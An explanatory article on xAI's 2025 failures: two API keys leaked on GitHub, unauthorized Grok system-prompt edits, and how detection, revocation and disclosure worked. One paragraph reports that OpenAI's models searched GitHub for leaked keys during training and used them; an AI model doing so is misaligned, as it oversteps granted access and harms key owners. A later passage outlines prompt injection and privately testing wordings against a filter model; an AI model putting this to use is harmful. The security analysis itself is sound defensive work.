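# Leaked API keys and unauthorized system-prompt changes at xAI

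## xAI, Grok, and what API keys and system prompts do

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Its best-known product is Grok, a chatbot that runs on the company's own large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it in answer to a question. In 2025 xAI had five failures of a fairly mundane kind. Twice, somebody published an API key, a secret string that opens the company's models to whoever holds it. Three times, Grok gave censored or bizarre answers after a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI places in front of a user's message. As far as anyone has shown, none of this involved a break-in. To follow what went wrong, it helps to know how a request reaches a Grok model and how xAI's instructions get there with it.

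### One company, several names

The company was called xAI throughout 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought it in February 2026 (Gerut, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, 2026). Under the xAI *Terms of Service* (2026) that took effect that April, users still contracted with X.AI LLC, a Nevada company. xAI rebranded as SpaceXAI in July, and on October 4 Musk agreed to an X user's suggestion to rename it SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked this to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The current consumer contract, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) of October 27, is with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas.

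The company's older names are still in use. Its *API Reference* (2026) uses the newest name, SpaceXSI, but its *Quickstart* guide for developers uses the previous one, SpaceXAI, and still has them store their key in a setting called XAI_API_KEY. All five incidents happened while the company was called xAI, so that remains the least confusing name for it.

### The app, the bot and the API

Anyone can ask Grok a question through its app or website. On X, the social network that became part of the same company in March 2025, users can also tag @grok in a post, and the automated account replies publicly. Software developers mostly use the paid API (application programming interface) instead, which lets their own programs send text to the models and receive text back.

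SpaceXSI's consumer terms cover the Grok app but not Grok on X, where users must accept X's terms. Businesses that build on the API agree to SpaceXSI's enterprise *Terms of Service* (2026), which require them to keep login credentials strictly confidential and to report any loss or misuse immediately. The two leaked keys of 2025 gave access to the API, while the prompt incidents of May and July affected public replies on X.

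### One API request, from key to answer

A developer who wants to use the API opens an account in xAI's web console, adds credits and creates a key. xAI shows the full key only when it is created and a redacted version afterwards, so the developer has to copy it somewhere. The SpaceXAI guide suggests storing the key in an environment variable, which is a value the operating system passes to programs, or in a small text file named .env in the project's folder.

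The developer's program then sends a short message to xAI's server. In the guide's example, the message names a model, grok-4.7, and asks it to fix a faulty function for computing a median. An extra line, headed "Authorization", contains the word "Bearer" and the key. The server looks up the key. According to xAI's *Accounts and Authorization*, each key belongs to a team and is recorded under the user who created it. The record also includes a list of permissions, a switch for disabling the key, and, optionally, an expiry date and limits on requests per second or per minute. If the key passes the checks, the server returns the model's answer and xAI charges the account.

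A new key has no permissions, and every request with it fails until its creator grants some. The creator can allow particular models and particular functions, which is the principle that security engineers call least privilege: give each key only the access its task needs. The creator can also enter a wildcard that grants everything at once. (These are the current rules. Some details may have been different in 2025.)

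Nothing in the request proves who sent it. The word "Bearer" means that whoever holds the key can use it, as with a bearer bond. People who log in to a bank can confirm the login on their phone, but a program running unattended can't, so the key has to be enough by itself. GitGuardian's *X AI API Key*, a reference page from a company that searches code for leaked secrets, lists restriction by internet address as unsupported, so a customer can't limit an xAI key to the computers in its own office. OpenAI warns its own customers that a stranger with a leaked key could use the API through their account.

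A stranger who obtains an ordinary customer's key can mostly just run up that customer's bill, but an insider's key can give access to models unavailable to customers. Both of the 2025 leaks were of this more serious kind. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported the first leak, which was by an xAI employee. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* covered the second, which was by a staffer of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body.

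Keys tend to leak through repositories, which store code along with its full history. Each recorded change is called a commit. GitHub, the most widely used host for repositories, lets owners make them private or public. A .env file sits in the same folder as the code, so a careless commit can include it. Deleting the file in the next commit does not help much, because the earlier version stays in the history. xAI's *Security* (2026) advises customers to treat keys like passwords or credit card details and to keep them out of source code and public repositories.

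The remedy for a leaked key is to revoke it, so that it no longer works at the service that issued it. An xAI customer can disable a key, delete it permanently, or rotate it, which replaces the secret string and permanently invalidates the old one. Taking down the file that exposed the key is much less effective, because anyone who has already copied the key can still use it.

### Querying a model, holding it, running it

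An ordinary API key lets its holder send questions to a model and receive answers. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay on xAI's servers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on other hardware indefinitely and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and xAI could not shut it off. xAI can cut off a stolen key by revoking it, and the thief then keeps only the answers already received.

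SpaceXSI's reference pages separate the functions that query models from those that manage keys, teams, billing and audit records. The management functions have a separate address and require separate management keys, so an ordinary key is not designed to let its holder create more keys or read the audit log. The record for a management key also has a field for internet address ranges, which the record for an ordinary key lacks. None of the documented functions edits the instructions that Grok follows on X.

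Querying can still do harm. Ordinary keys can give access to files as well as chat, so a key with broad permissions might expose documents that a team has uploaded. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data chosen for a particular use, and someone who asks that model enough questions can extract some of what it learned from the data.

### From a tagged post to a published reply

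The article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* defines a system prompt as instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's messages and that developers use to direct its responses. These instructions range from broad to oddly specific. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) records an instruction from OpenAI's coding tool Codex that bans talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

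xAI writes Grok's system prompts as templates. It has posted copies on GitHub since May 2025, and the SpaceXAI account there describes them as prompts for the chat assistant and for the @grok bot. A template works like a form letter, with gaps to fill and passages that appear only under certain conditions. A Chinese repost of the chat assistant's template, Volcengine's *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习*, gives a good idea of the mechanism. A line about searching the web drops out if search is off. A passage about remembering past conversations appears only if that feature is on, and the directions for erasing a memory use the word "tap" on a phone and "click" on a computer.

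For example, a user might see a post about a football transfer, tag @grok underneath and ask whether the story is true. Software detects the tag, fetches the bot's template and fills in the variables to produce the finished system prompt. It then adds the user's question and the original post. A search of X and the web may add some recent results. The model receives all of this as one long text and generates an answer, which the @grok account posts under the question.

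The templates document the first part of that sequence. The rest is the usual pattern for chatbots with search, and xAI's internal version may differ in detail. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes the same arrangement in its own search product, where the model receives the user's query and the retrieved results, and the system prompt influences how it answers from them.

The process starts over with each tag, which matters for the incidents. The model does not retain its instructions between replies, so it receives them in full each time.

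### What one line can do

Suppose an employee adds the sentence "End every answer with the current weather in Reykjavik" to the live template. The football fan now gets an answer about the transfer followed by the weather. The same happens to a person asking about a tax form and to everyone else who tags the bot from then on, in any language. The edit requires no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the employee removes the sentence, the next reply won't include the weather, but the replies already on X stay there until someone removes them.

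A weather report in an answer is easy to notice. An instruction that applies only to certain topics, or that asks for a certain slant, would show up in only some answers, partly because models follow instructions imperfectly. Users might need a while to see a pattern, and they could not easily tell an edited prompt from a quirk of the model.

The same property makes the prompt convenient for correcting a model's behavior. Retraining a model takes data, computing time and new tests, while adding a sentence to the prompt takes minutes. In July 2025, Grok 4 had been giving its surname as Hitler after looking itself up online. Willison (2025) found the commit with xAI's fix, an added instruction that outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" about Grok's own identity. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

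A commit to the public repository changes the published copy of Grok's system prompt. Users get answers from production, the live system, whose prompt matches the published copy only if xAI keeps the two in sync.

### Code review and change control

Changing a single line affects every user, so software companies usually try to stop any one person from changing a live product alone. In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change before it goes in and can send it back. Change control is the broader set of rules and technical barriers that govern who may alter a live system, what checks must come first, and what record is kept.

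Decent change control would catch the Reykjavik sentence before it reached many users. The employee would submit it as a proposed commit, and a reviewer would ask why it was needed. If the reviewer approved it, an automated test would run a few hundred typical questions through the model with the edited prompt, and someone would notice the answers mentioning the weather. If the tests missed it, the change would go first to a small share of users. A log would record the author's name, the time and the previous wording, so that whoever was on duty could restore the old prompt quickly.

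A second approval for system-prompt changes is much harder to skip when software enforces it. If only policy requires the approval and employees' accounts can edit the live prompt template directly, someone in a hurry can skip it, perhaps without meaning any harm. If the software refuses any change without a recorded approval, skipping it takes deliberate effort or unusually powerful access. Software enforcement also slows urgent repairs, so many companies keep an emergency route and review its use afterwards.

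xAI's own explanations turn on this point. After the May incident, according to *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, the company said that an employee had circumvented its code-review process, and it promised measures to prevent unauthorized changes to the prompt. About the February change, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote, in a post that Willison reproduces, that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

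### The five events of 2025

| Date | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An xAI employee changes Grok's prompt so that it ignores sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. | *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* |
| March 2 to May 1, 2025 | An xAI employee's API key is public on GitHub, and the leak becomes news on May 1. | KrebsOnSecurity |
| May 14, 2025 | After an unauthorized prompt change, the @grok bot brings up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies. | *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* |
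| July 8, 2025 | After a faulty update brings back old instructions, the @grok bot posts antisemitic replies. | Willison |
| July 2025 | A DOGE staffer publishes an xAI API key on GitHub. | Tom's Guide |

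## How two xAI keys were published on GitHub and what they opened

### A settings file in a public repository

On March 2, 2025, GitGuardian's scanner found a new xAI key in a .env file in a public GitHub repository. The scanner continuously reads public repositories and emails the commit's author when it finds a secret, a service GitGuardian has offered free to all developers since 2017. This alert was one of hundreds. The author's email address was at x.ai, which was unusual, but nobody at GitGuardian looked into it at the time.

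The key was still public and working two months later, when Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found it independently. He posted about it on LinkedIn and tagged GitGuardian, whose researchers then went back to their March alert. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the repository belonged to a member of xAI's technical staff.

Neither account explains how the file got there, and the employee did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity. Such files usually reach GitHub through routine work. *How to Fix a Leaked API Key* (Patel, 2026) uses the hypothetical example of a developer working late who gets some code to run and types three commands. The first, "git add .", selects everything in the folder for Git, the program that keeps a repository's history. The second records a commit, and the third sends it to GitHub. If the folder contains a .env file, that file is sent too. The developer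 may not see it, because many systems hide files whose names begin with a dot.

The standard precaution is a file called .gitignore, which lists the files Git should skip. The developer has to list a file there before Git starts tracking it, because Git keeps recording changes to files it already tracks. Strangers can see the key only if the repository is public. Some developers start a project in private and make it public months later, forgetting that this also publishes all the old commits. Nobody has said whether that happened here.

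Deleting the file afterwards leaves the key in the repository's history. A visitor can still find it easily by opening the commit that added the file or the one that removed it, since GitHub shows deleted lines. Anyone who copies the repository gets both commits. The owner can rewrite the history to remove the key from every version, but that doesn't change copies other people have already made.

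Other people do make copies, or at least look, and AI models now do some of the searching. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its models also used keys they found. One affected company was the email-testing service Mailinator, as Kenst learned when OpenAI wrote to ask for help reaching it (*OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, 2026). There is no evidence that a model found either xAI key.

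### What the first key opened

GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that the key had access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models. GitGuardian's write-up gives no total but lists five models, one of them public. The table also includes the only model name published from the second leak.

| Model | Leak | Description by those who found it | What the name suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-2-1212 | First | Public | Grok 2, version of December 12 |
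| grok-2.5V | First | Apparently unreleased | A successor to Grok 2, perhaps one that reads images |
| research-grok-2p5v-1018 | First | Apparently in development | An experimental version of grok-2.5V, dated October 18 |
| tweet-rejector | First | Apparently private | A filter for posts on X |
| grok-spacex-2024-11-04 | First | Apparently private | A Grok model for SpaceX, dated November 4, 2024 |
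| grok-4-0709 | Second | The newest model on the list | Grok 4, version of July 9 |

The dates inferred from the model names are fairly reliable. An unofficial copy of an old xAI API reference gives the creation time of grok-2-1212 as December 12, 2024. It also lists a public model called grok-2-vision-1212, so the "V" in grok-2.5V may well stand for "vision".

The models' purposes are harder to guess. A model called tweet-rejector might screen posts before they go into training data, or it might stop the @grok bot from publishing bad replies. The model grok-spacex might answer questions about rocket engines or customers' questions about satellite internet. The names of more than fifty other models have not been published, and nothing is known about what they do.

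An outsider can draw up such a list without prompting any model. xAI's *Models* documents a request that returns the name and creation time of every model the key can use, and the old reference already included this request. GitGuardian has said that its researchers stopped investigating and reported the leak to xAI once they saw what kind of models were there. It has not said whether they used this request. Neither GitGuardian nor Caturegli has published an answer from any of the private models.

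Nobody outside xAI has established what data the models were trained on, and the evidence is a list of model names. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that it "looks like" xAI had fine-tuned some of them on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data, though none of the published names mentions Tesla. GitGuardian was more cautious in its own write-up, where its researchers wrote that they "can only speculate" about the training data. Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in a cloud security company's catalog of incidents, states without qualification that some of the models were fine-tuned on sensitive data from Musk's other companies, which may be true but has not been confirmed.

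It is also odd that one employee's key opened so many unrelated models, including a vision model, a filter for posts and a model for SpaceX, since a key made for one job would hardly need them all. Under xAI's current rules, a wildcard permission covers every model available to the key's team. An outside customer who grants it gets only the models xAI sells to that customer, but for an employee on a team with access to internal models, the same setting could open dozens of them. The sample command in xAI's *Using Management API* creates this kind of key, open to all of a team's models and functions but with a cap on the number of requests. That guide dates from 2026, so it can't show how the employee's key was set up.

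### A key inside a script

The second leak came on Sunday, July 13, 2025, when Marko Elez, a 25-year-old DOGE employee, committed a script called agent.py to GitHub with an xAI key in it. This was a different key, since the first had stopped working in the spring. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the leak the next day in *DOGE Denizen Marko Elez Leaked API Key for xAI*. GitGuardian's scanner had again flagged the key first, and Caturegli had again checked what it opened, finding at least 52 models. He emailed Elez, and the repository soon disappeared.

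The mistake was also slightly different. A .env file keeps the key apart from the code, and one line in .gitignore would have kept it off GitHub. Elez's key was written into the program, so it was published along with the code. Randolph Barr, the security chief of the software firm Cequence, pointed to two remedies in CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key*. One is a secrets manager, which stores credentials outside the code and supplies them when the program runs. The other is a tool that scans repositories for anything resembling a key. Scanning is most useful before the code leaves the developer's computer.

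Much of the coverage overstated how secret the models opened by the second key were. Tom's Guide described all 52 as private, and CPO Magazine described them as in development. The original KrebsOnSecurity report called them only "52 different LLMs used by xAI". The one model it named, grok-4-0709, was almost certainly not secret. According to xAI's *Release Notes*, Grok 4 went on sale through the API in July 2025. An unofficial copy of the notes gives the day as July 9, which matches the model's creation date. Any paying customer could have been using it four days before the leak.

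The list probably included internal models, because xAI sold far fewer than 52 models at the time. But there is no public breakdown, and it isn't clear whether the SpaceX model or the post filter was still on the list in July.

### Who issued the second key?

No public account says who issued the key to Elez, or for what work. Before DOGE he had worked only for Musk's companies, including SpaceX, X and reportedly xAI. He may have kept a key from one of those jobs, which would mean xAI had failed to revoke the access of someone who had left. Or xAI may have given him the key for government work, which would raise the question of why a federal employee needed access to so many of its models. He could also have borrowed it from a friend at the company. The script's name is little help, since programmers use "agent" for almost any program that lets a model carry out tasks.

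An old key with a wildcard permission could have opened Grok 4 on the day of its release, because the permission would cover new models as they appeared. The key's access to Grok 4, then only four days old, therefore doesn't show that the key was new.

There is some reason to take the government explanation seriously. In its May report, KrebsOnSecurity cited a Reuters story that DOGE was using Grok heavily in its work, although Reuters could not establish how. But this does not connect this particular key to any federal project.

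xAI could settle at least part of the question. The old API reference describes a request that returns a key's name, its permissions, the time of its creation and the ID of the user who created it. The ID is a meaningless string to an outsider, but xAI could match it to a person.

### Who the first leaker worked for

KrebsOnSecurity's July report on Elez's leak wrongly attributes the spring leak to "another DOGE employee". The site's own May report had described the spring leaker as a member of xAI's technical staff. GitGuardian's account fits the May report, since the commit carried an x.ai email address. CPO Magazine repeated the July report's error.

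On the available evidence, the first leaker worked for xAI, and only the second is known to have worked for DOGE. People did move between Musk's companies and DOGE, so the first leaker could have worked for both, but the July report offers no evidence of this and neither of the earlier accounts mentions it. The July report most likely linked the first leaker to DOGE by mistake, because the May report discussed DOGE's use of AI at some length right after describing the leak.

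An xAI employee leaked the first key and a DOGE employee leaked the second, so the leaks don't reflect mainly on DOGE, as they would if its workers had leaked both. Both keys belonged to xAI and gave access to a long list of its models.

### What a stranger could have done with the keys

The most certain harm is that anyone with either key could have used xAI's models without paying. The old reference's prices for grok-2-1212 work out to $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or a piece of one. A thief would have had to generate 100 million tokens to run up a $1,000 bill for output. That is trivial for a company of xAI's size, and on an employee's account it might have been only an internal cost. If a thief had used a key to write malware or scam emails, xAI's records would also have linked that activity first to the key's owner.

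The access would also have let a competitor examine unreleased models. The competitor could have run standard tests on grok-2.5V to learn roughly how good it was and, with enough queries, even trained its own model on the answers. This may not have been worth much. xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, before GitGuardian's first alert, so a model numbered 2.5 was probably already behind the company's best. The July key might have given access to something more valuable, but the only model named in connection with it was on public sale.

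Extracting company secrets is the most serious plausible harm and also the most uncertain. Language models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, especially passages that occur many times. Someone with access to grok-spacex could have asked about unpublished parts or procedures, or typed the start of an internal document and let the model continue it. GitGuardian thought careful questioning could have revealed intellectual property belonging to X, Tesla or SpaceX.

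Someone could extract secrets by questioning the model only if its training data contained them and it had learned them well enough to repeat them. The questioner would then have to tell real secrets from invented ones, which is difficult for an outsider because models produce false specifications as fluently as true ones. A former SpaceX engineer would have a much better chance than a random thief.

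KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the models appeared to be custom-made "for working with internal data", but this does not necessarily mean they were trained on it. A company can build a model that reads internal documents well and then supply the documents with each request. A thief who queried such a model could use its reading ability but would not get the documents' contents. The names on the list are consistent with either training on internal data or supplying it with each request.

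Unless xAI had given its own staff early access, the keys probably opened no store of documents or past conversations, because xAI released the features that keep them after both leaks. Collections, which stores uploaded files for searching, came out in August 2025. A version of the API that can keep track of earlier exchanges followed in September, and Files in November. A broad xAI key can now expose a team's stored documents, which would have been an easier target than a model's memory.

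Claims that an intruder could have altered Grok have much weaker support. Carole Winqwist, marketing chief of GitGuardian, a company that sells leak detection, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker could use the access for prompt injection, "to tweak the (LLM) model", or to try to plant code in the supply chain.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Someone with a leaked key could try this, but each API request is separate, so it would distort only the attacker's own answers. To affect other people, the text has to reach a model they are using. Anyone on X can do that without a key by writing a post and tagging @grok. The key could still have been useful if tweet-rejector filtered posts, because an attacker could have tested thousands of wordings against it in private and published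 only those that got through. This is a real risk and requires only query access, but it depends on a guess about what the model was for.

To change the model itself, an attacker would need to alter its weights, retrain it, or replace the version that xAI runs for its users. The old xAI reference covers sending messages to a model, listing models, splitting text into tokens and looking up a key's details, none of which changes a model. Account administration requires a separate management key, and xAI did not offer its management functions to customers until June 2025, after the first leak. Employees' keys could conceivably also have worked with internal functions that xAI has never documented, but no one who examined the leaked keys has reported any.

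In a supply-chain attack, an intruder adds malicious code to software that other people install or build on. This normally requires permission to change a repository or publish a package, and a key for querying models grants neither. An attacker might get that permission indirectly if the leaked repository also contained other passwords, or if a private model output one that it had memorized. GitGuardian reported a single key, and neither it nor KrebsOnSecurity described any such route.

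Nobody has reported misuse of either key. Wiz's entry on the first leak lists its impact as "responsible disclosure", meaning that the researchers told the company and did no damage. But the first key was publicly available for two months, and outsiders would have had no way to see whether a thief was using it to send queries. xAI's usage records might show whether requests came from unauthorized users, but the company did not answer KrebsOnSecurity's questions about the first leak.

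There have been no reports of exposed user or government data either. Caturegli said there was no indication that the first key could reach such data, so the Tom's Guide headline about a risk to "your data" went further than the facts. The July leak caused more alarm because Elez's other job gave him access, according to KrebsOnSecurity, to sensitive databases at the Social Security Administration, the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. No one has shown that the xAI key opened any of them. The security analyst Gabrielle Hempel told CPO Magazine that the leaked models were "now embedded in defense infrastructure", but xAI announced its Pentagon contract only the day after the leak, and no published evidence connects the key to military systems. Caturegli worried that a developer who couldn't keep an API key private might be just as careless with government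 records.

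## Why the keys still worked after the leaks were reported

GitGuardian's scanner flagged both keys, but both kept working afterwards. Detecting a leak does not disable the key. Someone also has to notify a person who can revoke it, and that person has to do so. The company then has to investigate who used the key before it was revoked.

| Stage | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | GitGuardian's scanner, March 2, 2025 | GitGuardian's scanner, after the commit of July 13, 2025 |
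| Notice to the person who published it | Automated email, March 2 | Email from Philippe Caturegli, by July 14 |
| Notice to xAI | Email from GitGuardian, April 30 | No direct notice reported |
| Repository removed | Hours after xAI's reply to that email | Shortly after Caturegli's email |
| Key revoked | At about the same time | Still working on July 14, with no later report |
| Findings about misuse | None published | None published |

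### Fifty-nine days, then less than one

The March email went to the xAI employee who had made the commit, and that person could probably have disabled the key in a minute. Nobody has explained why they didn't. The employee may have missed the email or taken it for a scam. There is no sign that xAI's security team heard about the leak at that point.

Caturegli posted on LinkedIn about two months later, so readers may have known before xAI did that someone had found an xAI key on GitHub. Neither GitGuardian nor KrebsOnSecurity mentions whether Caturegli had tried to contact xAI first.

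After confirming that the key still worked, GitGuardian's researchers looked for someone at xAI to tell. Many companies list a contact for security reports in a file called security.txt, which has a standard format and web address set out in the internet standard RFC 9116. xAI's site had no such file. X's site had one, but it had expired in January 2024 and led to Twitter's old page on HackerOne, a platform for bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The researchers searched the web and found a newer HackerOne page for X, which seemed to cover xAI, and an xAI security page mostly about protecting users' data. They eventually settled on the address safety@x.ai, after what they called "a few unnecessary hours".

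GitGuardian wrote to xAI at 11 a.m. Eastern time on April 30. About 12 hours later, xAI replied and asked GitGuardian to submit the report through HackerOne, so that xAI could analyze the problem and give GitGuardian credit. A few hours after that, the repository disappeared and the key stopped working. xAI did not tell GitGuardian about either change.

The email may not have prompted the fix. Caturegli's post was already public, and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had asked xAI for comment for the story it ran on May 1. Any of the three could have reached someone who knew what to do.

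The direct report on April 30 came 59 days after the first alert on March 2. If "a few hours" means three to six, xAI then took 15 to 18 hours to revoke the key. Nearly all of the delay came before anyone is known to have told the company's security staff.

If the key the employee published on March 2 had been set to expire 24 hours after its creation, it would have stopped working by March 3, even if everyone ignored the March email. That would have cut the 59 days to one at most. The employee would have needed a new key every day, but a program can fetch one automatically from a company's login system. A thief who scans GitHub with software could still find and use a key within a day, so expiry limits the damage from a leak but does not prevent it.

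### The second key outlived its repository

In the July leak, Marko Elez, who published the key, seems to have reacted quickly, since his repository came down shortly after Caturegli emailed him. But when KrebsOnSecurity published its story on July 14, Caturegli said the key still worked. CPO Magazine later repeated this, and nobody has since reported that xAI revoked the key. xAI probably did so soon after the story appeared, but that is a guess.

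Elez may not have been able to revoke the key himself. In xAI's current system, ordinary team members can list only the keys they created, while administrators can list everyone's. If the key belonged to a colleague, Elez would have had to ask that person or an administrator to disable it. He could certainly take down the repository alone, but anyone who had already copied the key could learn from the news that it still worked.

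Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that the repeated exposure was a sign of "deeper negligence and a broken security culture". Two leaks alone are not much evidence for that. Developers publish xAI keys fairly often, at a rate of 10 for every million commits according to GitGuardian's reference page, and most of those keys presumably belong to customers.

The timing is more worrying, because ten weeks after the first leak became news, someone who worked for the government had another key that gave access to about 50 models. An investigation of the first leak should have included a search for other keys with the same weakness. Management functions that xAI released on June 6, 2025 now let an administrator filter a team's keys by permission, which would find every key with a wildcard. xAI has not described any review. It may have searched and missed this key, or issued the key afterwards.

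### What xAI could still learn about misuse

The long delay may also have destroyed evidence. xAI currently deletes the text of API requests and responses automatically after 30 days. If the same rule applied to employees' keys in 2025, by April 30 xAI could no longer read anything a stranger had asked its private models before March 31, which covers the first four weeks of the exposure.

Other records may have lasted longer. SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* page gives a retention period of 180 days for security logs, including access logs. The company's Usage Explorer tool breaks down a team's API use by key and model and can filter it by the sender's internet address. A burst of traffic to grok-spacex from an unfamiliar address would be easy to spot there, but xAI would have to guess what the model had revealed. The separate audit log, which xAI opened to customers' administrators in February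 2025, covers events such as changes to keys and team membership, so it would be more useful for finding out who issued Elez's key.

### Stopping the key at GitHub

The earliest place to stop a leak is the upload. GitHub's push protection feature checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it recognizes a secret. Developers can override the block, but only knowingly. Push protection would have worked equally well on the first leaker's settings file and on Elez's script.

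GitHub has to know what a company's keys look like before it can block them. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support (May 2025)* (2025) announced a detector for xAI keys only on May 19, 2025, 18 days after the first leak became news. GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025), an August 5 summary of changes over the previous two months, lists push protection for xAI keys. This protection probably arrived too late for Elez's commit of July 13. If it was already active, either his repository did not use it or he overrode it.

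With the detector alone, GitHub could show a warning in the repository's security tab, which GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* calls a user alert. This alert has the same weakness as the March email, because it goes to the people who run the repository and not to the company that issued the key. On July 22, GitHub (2025) began checking whether leaked xAI keys are still active, for repositories that have the feature turned on. This might help a developer who has deleted the file and thinks the problem is solved.

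A company can also monitor what its own staff publish. Since July 1, 2026, GitHub (2026) has offered a preview of a service that scans all public repositories and alerts a company when one of its people leaks a secret. The service identifies them by their membership in the company's GitHub account or by a work email address. The first leaker's commit carried an x.ai address, so the service could have alerted xAI's security team on March 2 had it been available then. It might well have missed Elez's leak, because he was working for DOGE by that time, unless his GitHub account still had some link to xAI. According to GitHub's *Public monitoring for secret scanning*, only enterprise customers with one of its paid security products can use the service. It is not publicly known whether xAI uses it.

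GitHub, which had a product to sell, exaggerated when it said in its announcement that leaks outside a company's own repositories had been "nearly impossible to find". GitGuardian's scanner had found the first xAI key, but nobody had arranged for alerts about x.ai addresses to reach xAI's security staff.

Automatic reporting to the issuer would have made the most difference. Through a partner program, GitHub forwards keys found in public repositories to the company that issued them, which decides how to respond. GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026) mentions revoking the key and notifying administrators as possible responses for the email service Resend, which joined the program in July 2026. The issuer can act even if the person who leaked the key hasn't read the warning, has left the company or lacks permission to disable the key.

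The program was open to AI companies well before the first leak. GitHub (2024) announced in August 2024 that Anthropic had joined and would revoke any exposed keys GitHub sent it. xAI does not seem to have been a member in the spring of 2025. In its May announcement, GitHub marked xAI keys for only one of three services, most likely user alerts. xAI had joined by May 2026, judging by its security FAQ. In the version updated that month, xAI tells customers that it disables keys leaked on GitHub and emails their owners.

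xAI gives no start date. The second key is a clue, because automatic revocation should have killed it soon after Elez published it, and it was still working the next day. Either xAI joined later or the system failed on an unusually important key. The first explanation seems more likely.

### Making a stolen key less useful

The remaining technical controls limit what a stranger can do with a key once it leaks. xAI was already recommending one of them, least privilege, in *Create API Key*, a guide from the time of its early Grok-1 model.

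Following that advice would not have shortened the 59 days, but it would have made the leak much less serious. A stranger with a key limited to grok-2-1212 could have used only that model, which was already on public sale. The employee may have needed all the private models that the leaked key gave access to, but a separate key for each project would still have been safer.

xAI's keys can also have an expiry date now, after which the server rejects them. It is not clear when xAI introduced this. The sample command in xAI's current guide sets no expiry date, though it does limit the key to 100 requests a minute. That sounds strict, but it allows 144,000 requests a day, or about 8.5 million over 59 days. A cap like this mainly protects a customer's bill and xAI's servers. It would hardly slow down someone questioning a model about rocket parts.

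Network limits would have been more effective. xAI doesn't offer them to customers for ordinary keys, but it runs the servers, so it could have refused all requests for internal models from outside its own network, whatever key was used. Both leaked keys would then have been nearly useless to outsiders. Employees working from home would have had to connect to the company network first, as is routine at many firms.

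Customers may now have another option in mutual TLS, which requires the caller's computer to identify itself with a certificate. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that keeps copies of xAI's documentation, lists a page on it. If customers can make the certificate compulsory, a copied key alone will no longer be enough to use the API.

Usage alerts would help once a thief starts using the key. The Usage Explorer could in principle reveal this, but an administrator has to open it and look. The closest thing to an automatic alert in the public documentation is a notice that xAI displays when a customer has used 80% of its monthly spending limit, and even that appears on a console page. A careful thief who sent a few hundred questions would not come close to most limits. An alert about requests from an unfamiliar IP address would work better. In the first case, such an alert should have gone off by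 the end of April, when Caturegli and GitGuardian tried the key themselves.

Caturegli told KrebsOnSecurity that the first exposure pointed to "weak key management and insufficient internal monitoring". The key worked for a long time and gave access to many models, which is good evidence of weak key management. Insufficient monitoring is plausible, but Caturegli could not see xAI's internal systems. If only the researchers used the key, monitoring would have had little to find before April.

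### An inbox or a bounty program?

GitGuardian was most critical of how xAI received its report. Its researchers wanted no reward and had had bad experiences reporting leaks through bounty programs. They argued that HackerOne's staff would have to assess the report before passing it on, which could take hours or days while the key stayed live. They thought a company of xAI's size needed its own incident response team instead of sending urgent reports to a bounty platform. They also objected to the silence afterwards, since they could have wasted time filling in a form about a problem that xAI had already fixed.

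OpenAI has taken a similar position on reporting flaws it finds in other companies' software. Under its disclosure policy, it prefers to use security email addresses and private reports on GitHub, and it generally does not take part in bounty programs.

There is also a good case for such programs. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites earlier research which found that the programs motivate researchers and help companies improve their security. A platform can also filter out worthless reports and keep a record of the rest, whereas an email to a general address can easily get lost. The money attracts people who would not otherwise look for flaws, and xAI's program now pays up to $20,000 for a critical one.

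These advantages matter most for flaws that take skill to find and time to understand. A leaked key needs little analysis, so the company can check that it is real, disable it and sort out the credit later. xAI apparently did something like this in the end, because it revoked the key without waiting for the HackerOne form. Redirecting the report to HackerOne was bad practice, as GitGuardian said, but there is no evidence that it delayed the fix.

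GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, emphasizes xAI's poor handling of the April email more than the two months before it. Its March alert went only to the employee. A simple rule for forwarding alerts about company email addresses might have saved more time than a perfect security.txt file. Still, GitGuardian was offering a free service and had no duty to follow up with xAI. It also wrote that it did not blame xAI or its developers for the leak itself.

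xAI has since fixed the most obvious problem. Its site now has a security.txt file, and a version valid until June 2026 gives reporters a choice between HackerOne and the address vulnerabilities@x.ai. In the same file, xAI reserves safety@x.ai, the address that GitGuardian used, for problems with the behavior of its models. The current security page of SpaceXSI offers the same choice of HackerOne or email.

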